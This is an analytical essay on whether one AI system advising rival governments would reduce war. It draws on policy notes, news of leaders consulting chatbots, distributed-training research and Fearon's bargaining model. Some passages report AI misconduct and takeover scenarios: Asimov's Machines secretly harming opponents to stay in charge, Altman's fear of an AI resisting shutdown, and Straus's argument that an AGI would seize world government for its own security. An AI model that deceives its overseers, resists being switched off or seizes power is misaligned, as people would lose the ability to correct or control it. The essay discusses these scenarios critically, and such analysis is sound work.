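# A single AI adviser to world leaders, and whether it would reduce war

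## What a single AI adviser to world leaders would be

A shared adviser is one AI system, or a set of identical copies of one system, that advises the leaders of several states, including rivals. Nobody has built one for the world's governments, but presidents and prime ministers already ask commercial chatbots about matters of state. One advanced system could conceivably advise most governments, or even govern in their place. The hope is that states with the same good advice would fight less often.

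Suppose two neighbouring states have massed troops along a disputed border. The president of one asks an AI system how the other side would respond to a limited strike on a supply depot. An hour later, the prime minister of the other asks the same system whether an attack is coming. If the system keeps one memory for all its users, that memory now contains the answer to her question, and the people who run the system must have decided in advance how it should respond. It could pass on the warning, refuse to answer, or answer as though the president had never asked. A president who knows that the system passes on warnings will ask somebody else. If the two leaders use separate copies of one model, neither copy has a record of the other conversation, but the company that hosts them may have records of both. If each state has its own adviser, the prime minister gets only her own side's guess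 about whether an attack is coming.

The AI systems discussed here are large language models ("models" for short), which companies train on huge amounts of text. They can answer questions, reason in words and operate other software. As of December 2026, the best models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Methods for controlling and monitoring models are still imperfect.

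Plans for a world adviser often assume something stronger. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, defines AGI more strictly, as a system that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Any of these may be a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they cannot follow. Interpretability is how well people can work out why a system produced a given output, and also the research that tries to make this possible.

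### A joint system, a common supplier, or matched national advisers

In the most literal version, one body runs one system for every government. Forethought's note is unusually concrete about how joint ownership could work, though it concerns a project to build AGI rather than an advisory service. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that governments set up in the 1960s. Its founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as what rules the developers train into the model and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders. Because all other members together would hold at most 48 per cent of the votes, no major decision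 could pass without the United States.

Forethought worries that the United States might seize the whole project once AGI existed, so the plan includes protections for the smaller founders. Half the data centres would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could reassemble them unless two-thirds agreed.

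China is not a founder in this plan, on the note's assumption that Washington would refuse, though it could join later. If the two states at the border were Japan and China, Japan would hold a kill switch and China would be at best a junior member. Dividing the weights guards the model against theft, but a leader's questions would still reach whoever runs the machines that answer them. A joint body would need separate technical and legal barriers to keep those questions secret.

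Wider membership also has drawbacks. Forethought considers a project under the United Nations more legitimate but less feasible, and more prone to stalemate in the Security Council. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) says a global project would need perhaps unprecedented coordination, and that a successful one could become powerful relative to any single signatory. A member state might then no longer dare to use its switch. At the other extreme, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) examines a scenario in which the US government centralises AGI development in a project under its direct control. If such a project later offered its system to other governments, the US government would own the adviser and hold the switch, and its rivals would be confiding in an opponent.

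Current practice most resembles a common supplier, where one company owns a model that many governments use separately. Mint's *Sovereign AI, independent of America and China, is a pipe dream* describes the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sitting alongside presidents and prime ministers at the 2026 G7 summit.

The company's contracts and engineering determine what it can see, and outsiders often do not know the terms. In October 2026 two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House whether chatbot suppliers could keep or read its staff's prompts and train models on them, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records*. A leader's discretion offers only limited protection. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, consults ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat, and a representative said he never gives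 them sensitive information. A critic quoted in PC Gamer's *'We didn't vote for ChatGPT'* replied that a competent analyst can reconstruct a government's strategic thinking from small clues. A question about a supply depot would be such a clue in the border case.

Either the supplier or the customer can end the service. Anthropic refused to let the US government use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and President Donald Trump then ordered agencies to stop using it, as TechRadar's *'Anthropic's Claude models are no longer available'* reports. The State Department switched its internal chatbot to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had no information after May 2024, nearly two years before the switch. So a government can change suppliers if another is available, though with some drawbacks. A small state whose foreign ministry relied on one foreign company's model would be in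 a weaker position, and the company's home government could presumably order the company to cut off the service.

The owner can also change the adviser without switching it off. Raskin and Garcia wrote in a letter that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in July 2025 because of adjustments by Musk, according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* (2026). If twenty governments had relied on Grok that month, the fault would have reached all of them. A government can avoid depending on the supplier by running an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, on its own machines. But it can then alter its copy, and if it does, it and its rival no longer have the same adviser.

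Even unaltered copies of one model may give rivals different advice. In October 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, published an answer from Google's Gemini that supported his side of a dispute over whether the heads of investigative agencies should attend Cabinet meetings. The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026) reports that a critic, Na Kyung-won, cited a warning from Gemini against his argument and accused him of framing the question to get the reply he wanted. The article also cites the researchers Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler, who noted that chatbots can give different responses even to identical questions. This was a legal dispute inside one country, with much lower stakes than an invasion, but the same mechanism would apply to rival leaders. A shared model would give them a shared view only if they asked it comparable questions and it answered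 consistently.

States could also keep separate advisers and share only their methods for building and testing them. Each government would own its adviser, keep its secrets and be the only one able to shut the adviser off. This would no longer be a shared adviser, but it might provide some of the same benefit. If the president's adviser proposes a settlement, and the prime minister's experts know how its makers trained it and which tests it passed, those experts have some reason to believe that the reasoning behind the proposal is what it appears to be.

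States would need proof that the adviser in the president's office is the one they inspected. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) offers an analogy in the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let one another fly observation aircraft over their territory. The aircraft must use certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so the inspecting side gets only an agreed amount of information. The paper also notes that joint work on verification could oblige each side to disclose sensitive details of its own technology. To avoid this, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes mechanisms on AI chips that would act as a trusted third party between states, confirming that a rival keeps to a rule without revealing its other work. The devices would need enclosures that could resist tampering by highly motivated states. None of this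 is ready, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) still lists as an open technical problem how one country could show another that its AI systems have particular properties.

A mixed form is also possible. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how automated negotiators could bargain for each party while neutral systems, trusted by both sides, search for an agreement. The parties would share only the neutral systems, so the questions of ownership and secrecy would apply to those alone.

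Even perfect verification would cover only the adviser. The president could still feed it false information, or order the strike against its advice.

### From advising to governing

How much power any of these systems has depends on what leaders do with its output. A system might first inform leaders, then recommend a course of action, then come to be followed by habit, and finally make the decisions itself.

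Lee's office placed his use of Gemini on the lowest step, saying that he had checked legal facts and had not used the chatbot to make government decisions. But informing and recommending are harder to separate than that defence suggests. TIME magazine reported that Trump spent hours questioning Grok at a White House meeting with Musk in December 2025, including about how Venezuelans would react if US forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to IBTimes UK, an official who was there said that Grok described Maduro as deeply unpopular and predicted that many Venezuelans would celebrate. US forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and large numbers of Venezuelans did celebrate. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) points out that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. Still, a forecast of cheering crowds makes sending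 troops look less risky, so it can influence the decision even if nobody asks the chatbot what to do.

Kristersson's use ranks a little higher. He has described asking for a "second opinion" on what others have done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. The United Arab Emirates has gone further and given its Cabinet an AI adviser. These cases show that leaders will consult a model, in Trump's case on a question of war. They show much less about a shared adviser, because no rival government knowingly consulted the same system about the same crisis.

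Leaders can come to rely on an AI adviser out of habit, without any law requiring it. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, warned of Kristersson that the more he relies on AI for simple things, the greater the risk of overconfidence in it. PPC Land's *OpenAI CEO reveals dramatic cost reductions at Federal Reserve conference* reports that in July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, drew a comparison with chess, where a person and a machine together at first beat the machine alone, until the person had nothing left to add. He then asked what happens if a US president "cannot do better than following ChatGPT-7's recommendation but can't really understand it either". The president would still sign every order and the constitution would be unchanged, but a leader who overruled a system with a long record of being right, and then lost a war, would have to answer for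 it, while one who followed its advice would have an excuse.

A system decides, in the full sense, when its output takes effect without a leader's approval. Whether a public could validly consent to this is a separate question from whether it would work. It would also be harder to undo than giving the system any lesser role. A government can quickly drop a source of information, but after ten years of letting a system make decisions, it may no longer employ people who could make them.

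### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a governing machine is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, his book on control and communication in animals and machines, in 1948. That December, the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle discussed it in *Le Monde* under a headline announcing the approach of the "machine à gouverner", or governing machine. Triclot (2010) recounts this history in *La machine à gouverner*. According to Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal*, Dubarle envisaged machines that could administer human societies more efficiently than their members could. Isaac Asimov explored a similar idea in his short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), set in 2052, when four computers called the Machines manage the economies of the world's four regions. The Machines have begun to make small errors, and the World Co-ordinator suspects sabotage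 by an anti-Machine society. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, works out that the Machines are making the errors deliberately, doing slight harm to their opponents so as to stay in charge and concealing it to avoid resistance. The Machines bring peace by running the economy so well that people have nothing left to fight over, rather than by giving leaders good advice in a crisis. The story also illustrates the black-box problem, since the officials cannot tell whether the Machines are malfunctioning or acting deliberately.

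The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine. A shared adviser that any government can dismiss is not one. It would come close only at the last of the four steps, and only if nobody could take the power back. Under Bostrom's definition, a singleton could also form if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same values, because those values and the people who held them would together count as an agency. Governments that all deferred to copies of one model might move some way toward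 this without a formal agreement.

Bostrom argues that a good singleton could solve coordination problems that a world of independent powers may fail to solve. His first example is arms races, which he notes are costly even when no war follows. The case against a singleton is that everything depends on it going well. When a single state goes wrong, others may overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or give its reformers an example to copy. None of these remedies would exist under a bad singleton, and surveillance might make it permanent. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

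### Four claims

The hope that a shared adviser would mean fewer wars breaks down into four claims:

1. One system could come to serve every government.
2. Leaders would follow it.
3. It would have to be interpretable for them to trust it.
4. Its advice would reduce war.

Each of these conditions can fail while the others hold. The United States and China might refuse to use each other's models, leaving two blocs with separate advisers, even if the advice was sound. Or every government might have the same excellent system and its leaders might ignore it, as leaders have ignored excellent ambassadors.

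Unlike the other claims, the claim about interpretability sets a condition for leaders' trust, that they can understand the system's reasoning. If leaders would trust a system they cannot understand based on its record, the rest of the idea still stands and becomes easier to carry out. If they would not, and researchers cannot make the system interpretable, leaders will not follow it, or at least will have no good reason to.

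A single AI adviser might not reduce war even if everything else went well. Grok's reported forecast about Venezuela seems to have been right, and the military operation went ahead. An accurate adviser will sometimes predict that an attack would succeed with few losses, and a leader who believes the prediction may be more willing to order the attack.

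## How one system could come to advise every government

Governments could end up with a common adviser without voting for one. AI systems, or the machines that run them, could join into a single worldwide network. The first project to build AGI could become so powerful that it governed the world in practice, and other governments took its advice because they had little choice. Or leaders could, one after another, come to depend on a model that everyone else already used. None of this has happened, and each route includes a step that could easily fail.

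### A worldwide network

A "worldwide AI network" can mean at least three things. It can be one model that engineers train on machines in many places. It can be a group of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using other software) that pool their abilities, perhaps with people among them. Or it can be a model that one company runs and governments everywhere use over the internet. People easily confuse these, though they differ greatly in who is in charge.

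Companies train a model across several sites mainly because a single site may not get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible training run that would draw 10 gigawatts from a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, though Epoch AI expects companies to build bigger single sites first. Each site usually trains its own copy of the model on a different share of the data. The sites normally combine their changes after every batch of data so that the copies match again, which requires extremely fast connections. Over a typical home connection, training a model as large as China's DeepSeek v3 would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). A technique called DiLoCo lets each site process as many as 500 batches before the sites combine their changes,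 which cuts the traffic between them about 500-fold with a small loss of quality.

Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google DeepMind has used a newer version to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States. Models trained this way averaged 64.1 per cent on benchmark tests, against 64.4 per cent with conventional training. When the engineers deliberately knocked out whole groups of machines, training continued, and the machines later rejoined it. This resilience would weaken each government's control over a shared project. If an international project spread its training over several member states, a member that unplugged its data centre would slow the work but probably not stop it.

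Google controlled all the machines in that experiment, even though they were far apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls this distributed training and reserves "decentralised" for training with no central coordinator. In a fully decentralised run, anyone could add a machine without permission. The machines would exchange updates directly and check one another's work with cryptographic proofs, and if some dropped out, the rest would reorganise and continue. Nobody had built a complete system of this kind by mid-2025, although the start-ups Prime Intellect and Nous Research had trained models of around 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents.

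A model that nobody owns would appeal to rival states because neither would be confiding in a company from the other's country. But nobody could vouch for the model or withdraw it. Kryś and colleagues note that people working on decentralised AI recognise this "no off-switch" problem and have no clear solution.

Such a model would also have to be good enough for a president to use. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the computing power behind the leading models. Their computing power had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubted that the faster growth would last that long, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather so many machines. Spreading the work also wastes some computation.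 By a rough extrapolation, a run on 10,000 separate machines or clusters would need six times as much computation to match a centralised one. Kryś and colleagues also point out that the big cloud companies can quickly adopt any technique that works.

The idea of pooling many agents is more ambitious. The clearest plan comes from Craig Kaplan, an AI researcher who studied under the AI pioneer Herbert Simon and now runs a company called iQ. *Safe and Profitable SuperIntelligence* (Kaplan, 2024) starts with ordinary models, which may be black boxes. People customise them into agents with their own expertise and values. The agents then solve problems together on a shared network, using a common "symbolic" framework, meaning explicit rules and records that people can read. All participants vote on the system's ethics and behaviour. Under this plan, the network as a whole would be superintelligent,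 and no single agent would need to be.

Kaplan's model for this is human society, where people cannot read one another's minds but can see what others do and make laws about it. In Conversations with Zena's *Safe and Responsible SuperIntelligence with Dr. Craig Kaplan*, a podcast, he adds that some agents would watch others, because people could not keep up with machines that think thousands of times faster. He also says he does not want five people at OpenAI or Anthropic making ethical decisions for eight billion. (Whether such a network would really be easier to understand than one large model is a question for the discussion of interpretability below.)

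His main evidence comes from finance. Over 14 years he built a company that combined the stock predictions of ordinary investors, and by his account it powered a hedge fund that ranked in the top ten in 2018. This is a real achievement, but it is weak evidence that the method would work in statecraft. Pooling guesses about share prices works when individual errors cancel out, and price changes soon make it clear who was right. Agents advising on a border crisis would have to build on one another's reasoning, so an early mistake could affect every later step.

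Kaplan also has a commercial interest in the design. The white paper points readers to more than 1,800 pages of patent-pending inventions and disclosures, and calls the design the most profitable path to superintelligence. It suggests that whoever builds the first such system may extend its lead until it dominates the market. That is an odd promise for an open and democratic network, but it describes one way the world could end up with a single system. The paper also said in July 2024 that this approach could deliver safe superintelligence "today" with existing models, but no such network has appeared since.

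Even if Kaplan's network worked, whoever wrote the shared rules and counted the votes would still have a good deal of power. Governments would also object that the record that makes the network auditable would contain their questions. The president in the border dispute, for example, wants to ask about striking a supply depot without the neighbours learning of the question.

A network of this kind might also grow without anyone designing it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) calls this "patchwork AGI" and gives the example of a financial report. One agent takes the job and divides it up, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, a fourth runs the analysis, and the first writes up the result. None of them could have done the whole report alone. If enough agents traded enough skills in this way, the group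 might be able to do everything people can do, even though no member could. This might happen gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduced better software for dividing up the work, and people might not notice at first.

The paper gives two reasons to expect many AI systems rather than one. The first was that no single model came close to the full range of human abilities, and most could not finish software jobs longer than about three hours. That reason has weakened, because the best models can now handle much longer jobs. The second is that the best model is needlessly expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose a cheaper one that is good enough, which leaves room in the market for specialised agents. This still seems right, but it applies better to routine work such as invoicing than to war, where a government would presumably pay for the best advice it could get.

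A patchwork probably would not be a shared adviser in any useful sense, because two leaders could hire agents from the same market and get opposite advice, just as two traders can use the same stock exchange to make opposite bets. The market would begin to resemble one adviser only if a single orchestrator, the system that divides up the tasks and assembles the answers, came to handle most governments' business. Tomašev and colleagues want rules to stop any agent or orchestrator from becoming that powerful. They admit that somebody would have to enforce the rules centrally, and that powerful people, or the patchwork itself, might capture the enforcer. They also leave open whether agent markets would cross borders. If the markets stayed inside national economies, there would be many patchworks.

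A group of safe agents would not necessarily be safe either. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, a 2026 paper that builds on the patchwork hypothesis, points out that each agent can keep to its own rules while the group does something that nobody intended. For example, one agent might count troops, another estimate the odds and a third draft the recommendation. Each could pass its own tests, and together they could still produce a reckless memo.

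Governments need no new science to consult one company's model over the internet. The company copies its finished model to data centres in several countries, and a government's questions go to one of them. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman said that partners such as Microsoft and Oracle operate OpenAI's data centres. Before putting one abroad, he said, OpenAI needs to know who will run it, what work it will do, which model weights will be stored there and how secure it will be. He mentioned that a centre could be built like a US embassy or military base. That comparison may not reassure a host government, because an embassy answers to its own capital. As of October 2025, OpenAI had no plans to develop a custom model for any country.

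This network is the closest of these to a true shared adviser, and also the most centralised. Local data centres may ease worries about where governments' questions go, but the supplier still controls the model itself.

### The first AGI project as a world government

In most versions of the network idea, many parties keep some power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if one project got so far ahead that the others hardly mattered. The note is tentative. Its author describes it as work in progress on a line of research with no current plans to continue, and lists duller possibilities too, such as bottlenecks slowing AI down while competitors catch up. The argument goes like this:

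1. Developers find a way to make AGI reliably follow the rules they give it.
2. The governing board of the first AGI project chooses those rules and settles unclear cases, so it controls the AGI and the systems that the AGI helps to build.
3. AI improves so quickly from then on (an "intelligence explosion") that superintelligence soon follows.
4. Superintelligence gives the project an overwhelming advantage. It might automate 99 per cent or more of the economy, raise an army very rapidly, disarm other powers without bloodshed, or stop anyone else from building superintelligence.
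5. The project can now decide what happens to the world. It might hand power back, but only if it chose to.

How far this goes depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, how much the project can do without outside suppliers, and who runs it. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to end up as a world government, because the company's own government has far more force and can monitor the company and take it over. A government's project has no stronger authority above it at home.

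The argument looks weakest between the third and fourth steps, where it requires everyone else to fail to react in time. Other countries could threaten war, or refuse to supply components for making chips, unless the leading country gave them access to the model's weights. Forethought replies that a consortium could include the whole chip supply chain, and that it would have more force and fewer potential enemies than any one country. This partly answers the objection, but the first step toward world government would then be a treaty among allies, with the usual difficulties of treaties. Excluded states might also react violently, which is covered in a later section.

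Today's close race between AI companies is limited evidence against this argument, which depends mainly on how fast AI improves. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead. If AI keeps improving at an ordinary pace, that project will have a somewhat better model. If several years of progress fit into those six months, the project in second place could face weapons it does not understand. Forethought says nobody knows how fast an intelligence explosion would be.

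The evidence on concentration is slightly better. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centre held less than 2 per cent of the world's AI computing power in late 2025. One company can own many data centres, so the leading company's share would be larger. But if a project worked from a single site, almost all of the world's AI chips would be elsewhere, at least at first.

If such a project must exist, Forethought would prefer a coalition of democracies to run it under a temporary agreement. The coalition would offer outside countries large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, but little formal power. To say the system "advises" outside governments would be partly a euphemism, because they would have no vote over it and its owners could disarm them. Each coalition member would have a fixed share of the votes, so that no country could outvote the others by multiplying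 its population after AGI, for instance with digital citizens. Kaplan's promise of a vote for every participant has no obvious defence against a similar tactic.

Ira Straus, a supporter of world federation, argues in *AI will create a World Government* (2025) that dangerous technologies are multiplying faster than people can regulate them, and that competition between nations stops anyone from slowing down. He thinks an AGI could improve itself until it was able to set up a world government, and that it probably would, both to keep the world stable and to secure its own position. It could monitor individuals and even small physical changes so closely that it might leave people otherwise free. He admits that the same powers could produce a totalitarian nightmare.

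This version needs more assumptions than Forethought's, and some are shaky. Straus argues that if AGI is possible, it is inevitable given enough time, and he concludes that it will come soon, which does not follow. He also assumes that the AGI would want stability and its own survival, and would see governing people as the way to get them. Most importantly, he dismisses the possibility that several AGIs would compete in a single paragraph, because he thinks the first would probably race ahead and stop the others from emerging. He needs to prove this, since two AGIs that appeared a month apart in rival countries might be unable to suppress each other.

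The two arguments also differ on whether people could control the AGI. Forethought assumes that the project can make its AGI follow rules. Straus expects the AGI to rewrite whatever people program into it, so they could only keep talking to it and hope to persuade it. One of his proposals reverses the original idea, with the AGI making the decisions and people advising it.

### Leaders who cannot do without it

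Altman has described how AI models could take over without an intelligence explosion or a seizure of power. At a Federal Reserve conference on bank capital rules in July 2025, an audience member asked him what kept him up at night, according to the Fed's transcript. He named three fears. The first was that a hostile state or other bad actor might get superintelligence before anyone else, and the second was that people might lose control of an AI that resisted being switched off. The third was that models might "kind of accidentally take over the world" by becoming so useful and deeply embedded that people have to rely on them, and too clever for people to understand what they are doing.

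This was the context for his question, mentioned earlier, about a president who cannot improve on ChatGPT-7's recommendations. He also imagined handing OpenAI over to the model because he could no longer run the company better than the model could. Each decision to defer might be correct, he said, and give no cause for alarm, but society would still have transferred much of its decision-making to a system it did not fully understand.

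Competition would push leaders to use AI advisers. Altman recalled hearing from businesses that they knew the risks of adopting AI but feared they would not survive without it. A foreign minister whose counterparts all arrive at talks with excellent AI briefings might feel the same pressure. The briefings are also quick to produce. Alex de Waal, a scholar of conflict at Tufts University, tried a small version of Altman's scenario in the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* After the United States joined Israel in attacking Iran in 2026, he asked Claude for the memo that a national security adviser might have written beforehand, using only public material dated 26 February or earlier. Claude produced it in about four minutes. The memo put the chance of a rapid political collapse in Iran at 10 to 15 per cent and of a prolonged regional war at 40 to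 50 per cent, and warned that Iran would quickly close the Strait of Hormuz.

De Waal checked the dates of the memo's sources, but the memo is still weak evidence of foresight. He wrote the question knowing how the war had begun, and the model could have known about later events even though its sources were old. The memo is better evidence of convenience, since a president could have read it before the human advisers had met.

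The comparison with chess makes the scenario seem more inevitable than it is. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play any number of games, so everyone could see when human help made the play worse. Leaders face few wars, no two alike, and historians argue for decades about whether a decision was right. It could take a very long time to establish that a president had nothing left to add. Altman told the bankers that people still go to human doctors, even though he thinks ChatGPT diagnoses better than most of them. He also said he would not trust his own health to it without a doctor involved.

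People can depend on a tool without proof that it is better than the alternatives. Altman said that some young people already feel unable to make any decision without telling ChatGPT everything, and that this troubled him even if its advice was good. He has been inconsistent about which uses of AI are dangerous. In July 2025 he used an AI in charge of OpenAI as an example of how things could go wrong. In October he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he should be ashamed if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive, and that he thought this would be good for society. His company sells the product, so his predictions of how indispensable it will be deserve some caution, even when he presents them as worries.

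Even if presidents come to depend on AI models, they may not all depend on the same one. The president of the United States could follow ChatGPT while the president of China followed a model from Beijing. In the conversation with Cowen, Altman worried about "the whole world talking to this one model", which would learn from its users and gradually persuade them all of something without anyone intending it. Cowen replied that as a professor he found people rather hard to persuade. Altman gave no argument that everyone would use one model.

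### Why there will probably be several

Governments can currently choose between several AI models. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models at or near the frontier, and the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind. Models that far behind are good enough for most government work, so a state that distrusts every foreign supplier can fall back on an open-weight model.

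Some countries are also building their own models. The United Arab Emirates has funded the Falcon family, and Swiss public institutions released Apertus in 2025. The Mint article cited earlier calls sovereign AI independent of both America and China a pipe dream, and for most countries that may be true of the chips and the most advanced models. A narrower kind of independence is easier to get. A foreign ministry that adapts an open-weight model still relies on work done elsewhere, but nobody can cut off a copy that runs on the ministry's own computers.

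Cheaper training methods could widen the choice further. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that if developers can break training into pieces small enough for consumer hardware, networks of small organisations could build capable models without a giant data centre. Epoch AI thinks decentralised projects could produce larger open models that trail the leaders by less than the gap in computing power would suggest. Such models would not threaten OpenAI's business, but they would be good enough to prevent a monopoly on advice.

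Secrecy is probably the strongest reason for rivals to keep separate advisers. The Swedish prime minister's policy of telling his chatbots nothing sensitive is prudent, but it limits how much they can help him. An adviser cannot say much about whether to move troops without knowing where they are, and a leader at war would have to tell it nearly everything. Neither Washington nor Beijing will share its war plans with the other country's system. Even friendly governments have reason to hesitate. Altman told Cowen that conversations with an AI do not have the legal protection of those with a doctor or lawyer, and he named subpoenas as part of the problem. A foreign ministry that used an American service would have to consider whether American courts could order its conversations disclosed.

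Governments that use different suppliers could still get the same advice, because many products can run on the same underlying model. Tomašev and colleagues note that even whole teams of agents may be copies of a single agent. Twenty national advisers could run on only four models. Small states without the money or expertise to run their own adviser may take what an ally offers.

Unless one project gets as far ahead as Forethought imagines, the most likely result is a handful of systems, each serving a group of friendly or dependent governments. A shared adviser could still matter in disputes within a group, such as one between Greece and Turkey, NATO members that might well use the same American model. But the United States and China almost certainly would not share an adviser, even though a war between them is the one most people would want it to prevent.

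## Whether a shared adviser would remove the causes of war

If two rival governments did agree to use the same adviser, it could prevent a war between them only by removing some of their reasons to fight. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), gives an account of those reasons that much later work builds on. Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of the spoils the war would produce. Fearon asks why governments sometimes fail to reach such an agreement.

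### The bargaining range

Suppose the two neighbours with troops on the border each value the disputed land at 100. The president leads state A, and the prime minister leads state B. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take all the land, and the war would cost each side 10. A's expected gain from fighting is therefore 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50, and B's is 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. A will refuse any deal that gives it less than 50, and B will refuse any deal that gives A more than 70, because that would leave B with less than 30. Both sides prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to a war. Fearon calls this set of deals the bargaining range. Its width, 20, is the sum of the two sides' costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a settlement.

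This result depends on three assumptions. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if nobody knows it. Leaders must not enjoy gambling for its own sake (Fearon thinks Hitler may have been an exception). And the two sides must be able to divide the stake.

Now suppose the president puts A's chance of winning at 0.8, while the prime minister puts it at 0.5. The president expects 70 from a war, so demands at least 70. The prime minister expects 40, so will concede at most 60. No deal satisfies both, even though only their estimates have changed. If both then accept an adviser's estimate of 0.6, they can again agree on any amount from 50 to 70.

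The leaders could still settle if the adviser were wrong, as long as it misled them both in the same way. If it wrongly convinced both that A's chance was 0.9, the range would run from 80 to 100. B would give up about 30 more than the true odds justified, but nobody would fight. A shared mistake about who would win is therefore unfair to one side but not especially dangerous. It would be much worse if both leaders wrongly expected the other to back down, because each could then refuse to move.

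How much an adviser could help depends on why the leaders disagree. Fearon lists three possible reasons. National pride may distort their judgement. War is complicated, so analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions. Or each side may have private information about its own strength or resolve that its rival lacks. A good adviser could deal with the first two fairly easily, by giving both leaders the same careful analysis of facts they both already have.

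Fearon's reading of history suggests that better analysis would help a good deal. If private information about military strength were the usual source of disagreement, a leader who met unexpected firmness should conclude that the enemy was stronger than it had seemed. Fearon knows of no clear case of a leader reasoning this way in a crisis. He infers that leaders may disagree more often because the problem is complicated than because they keep secrets. This is one scholar's impression of the diplomatic record, but it is the most encouraging point in his article for anyone who hopes that better analysis would prevent wars.

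The 1904 war between Japan and Russia is less encouraging. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, and made no real concessions because they assumed Japan would not dare to attack. Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses, and knew how good its own untested army was. An adviser with Japan's files could have corrected the Tsar, but Japan would have had to hand them over, and its planned attack depended on Russia not having them.

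### What leaders would tell the adviser

Two states can agree about who would win and still fight, because they may not know how badly the other wants to avoid a war. Suppose both accept that A's chance of winning is 0.6. A's president does not know whether war would cost B 10, in which case B would concede up to 70, or 30, in which case it would concede up to 90. The president thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the cost is 30. A can demand 70 and be sure of getting it, or demand 90, with a 60 per cent chance of getting it and a 40 per cent chance of a war worth 50 to A. Demanding 90 yields 74 on average, so a rational president takes the 40 per cent risk of war.

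An adviser that knew how much B dreaded war and told A's president would end this gamble, since A would demand as much as B was willing to give. B's prime minister has good reason to prevent that. Suppose the president thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that B dreads war. Demanding 90 would then get A 66 on average, so A asks for the safer 70. If B does dread war, it keeps 30. If the adviser had revealed this, A would have asked for 90 and left B with 10.

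So a state that dreads war will deny it, both to its rival and to any adviser they share. Fearon proves that when A makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand, as here, an announcement that B loses nothing by making will generally change neither the demand nor the risk of war. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany's chancellor, in turn, avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, partly because the question would have revealed how firmly Germany was backing Austria.

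States can make a threat believable by doing something expensive that a bluffing state would avoid, such as mobilising troops. But these actions are believable largely because they make war more likely.

A shared adviser might get around some of this by gathering its own information. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, a blog post from a summer research project at the Stanford Existential Risk Institute, cites a 2021 study by Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke, which found that states with reconnaissance satellites were significantly less likely to be involved in military disputes with many casualties. The post treats this as only weak support for the idea that openness brings peace, because states that are watched find new ways to hide. It also cites a theoretical paper in which states with no secrets deliberately create some, for instance by arming unpredictably. Satellites can count tanks,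 but they reveal much less about how many deaths a government will accept, which is what the president in the example above needed to know.

Even with very good information, whether a crisis ends in war might depend a lot on chance. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why one crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If he is right, an honest adviser could give leaders only the odds of war, and it would take many crises to find out whether those odds were accurate.

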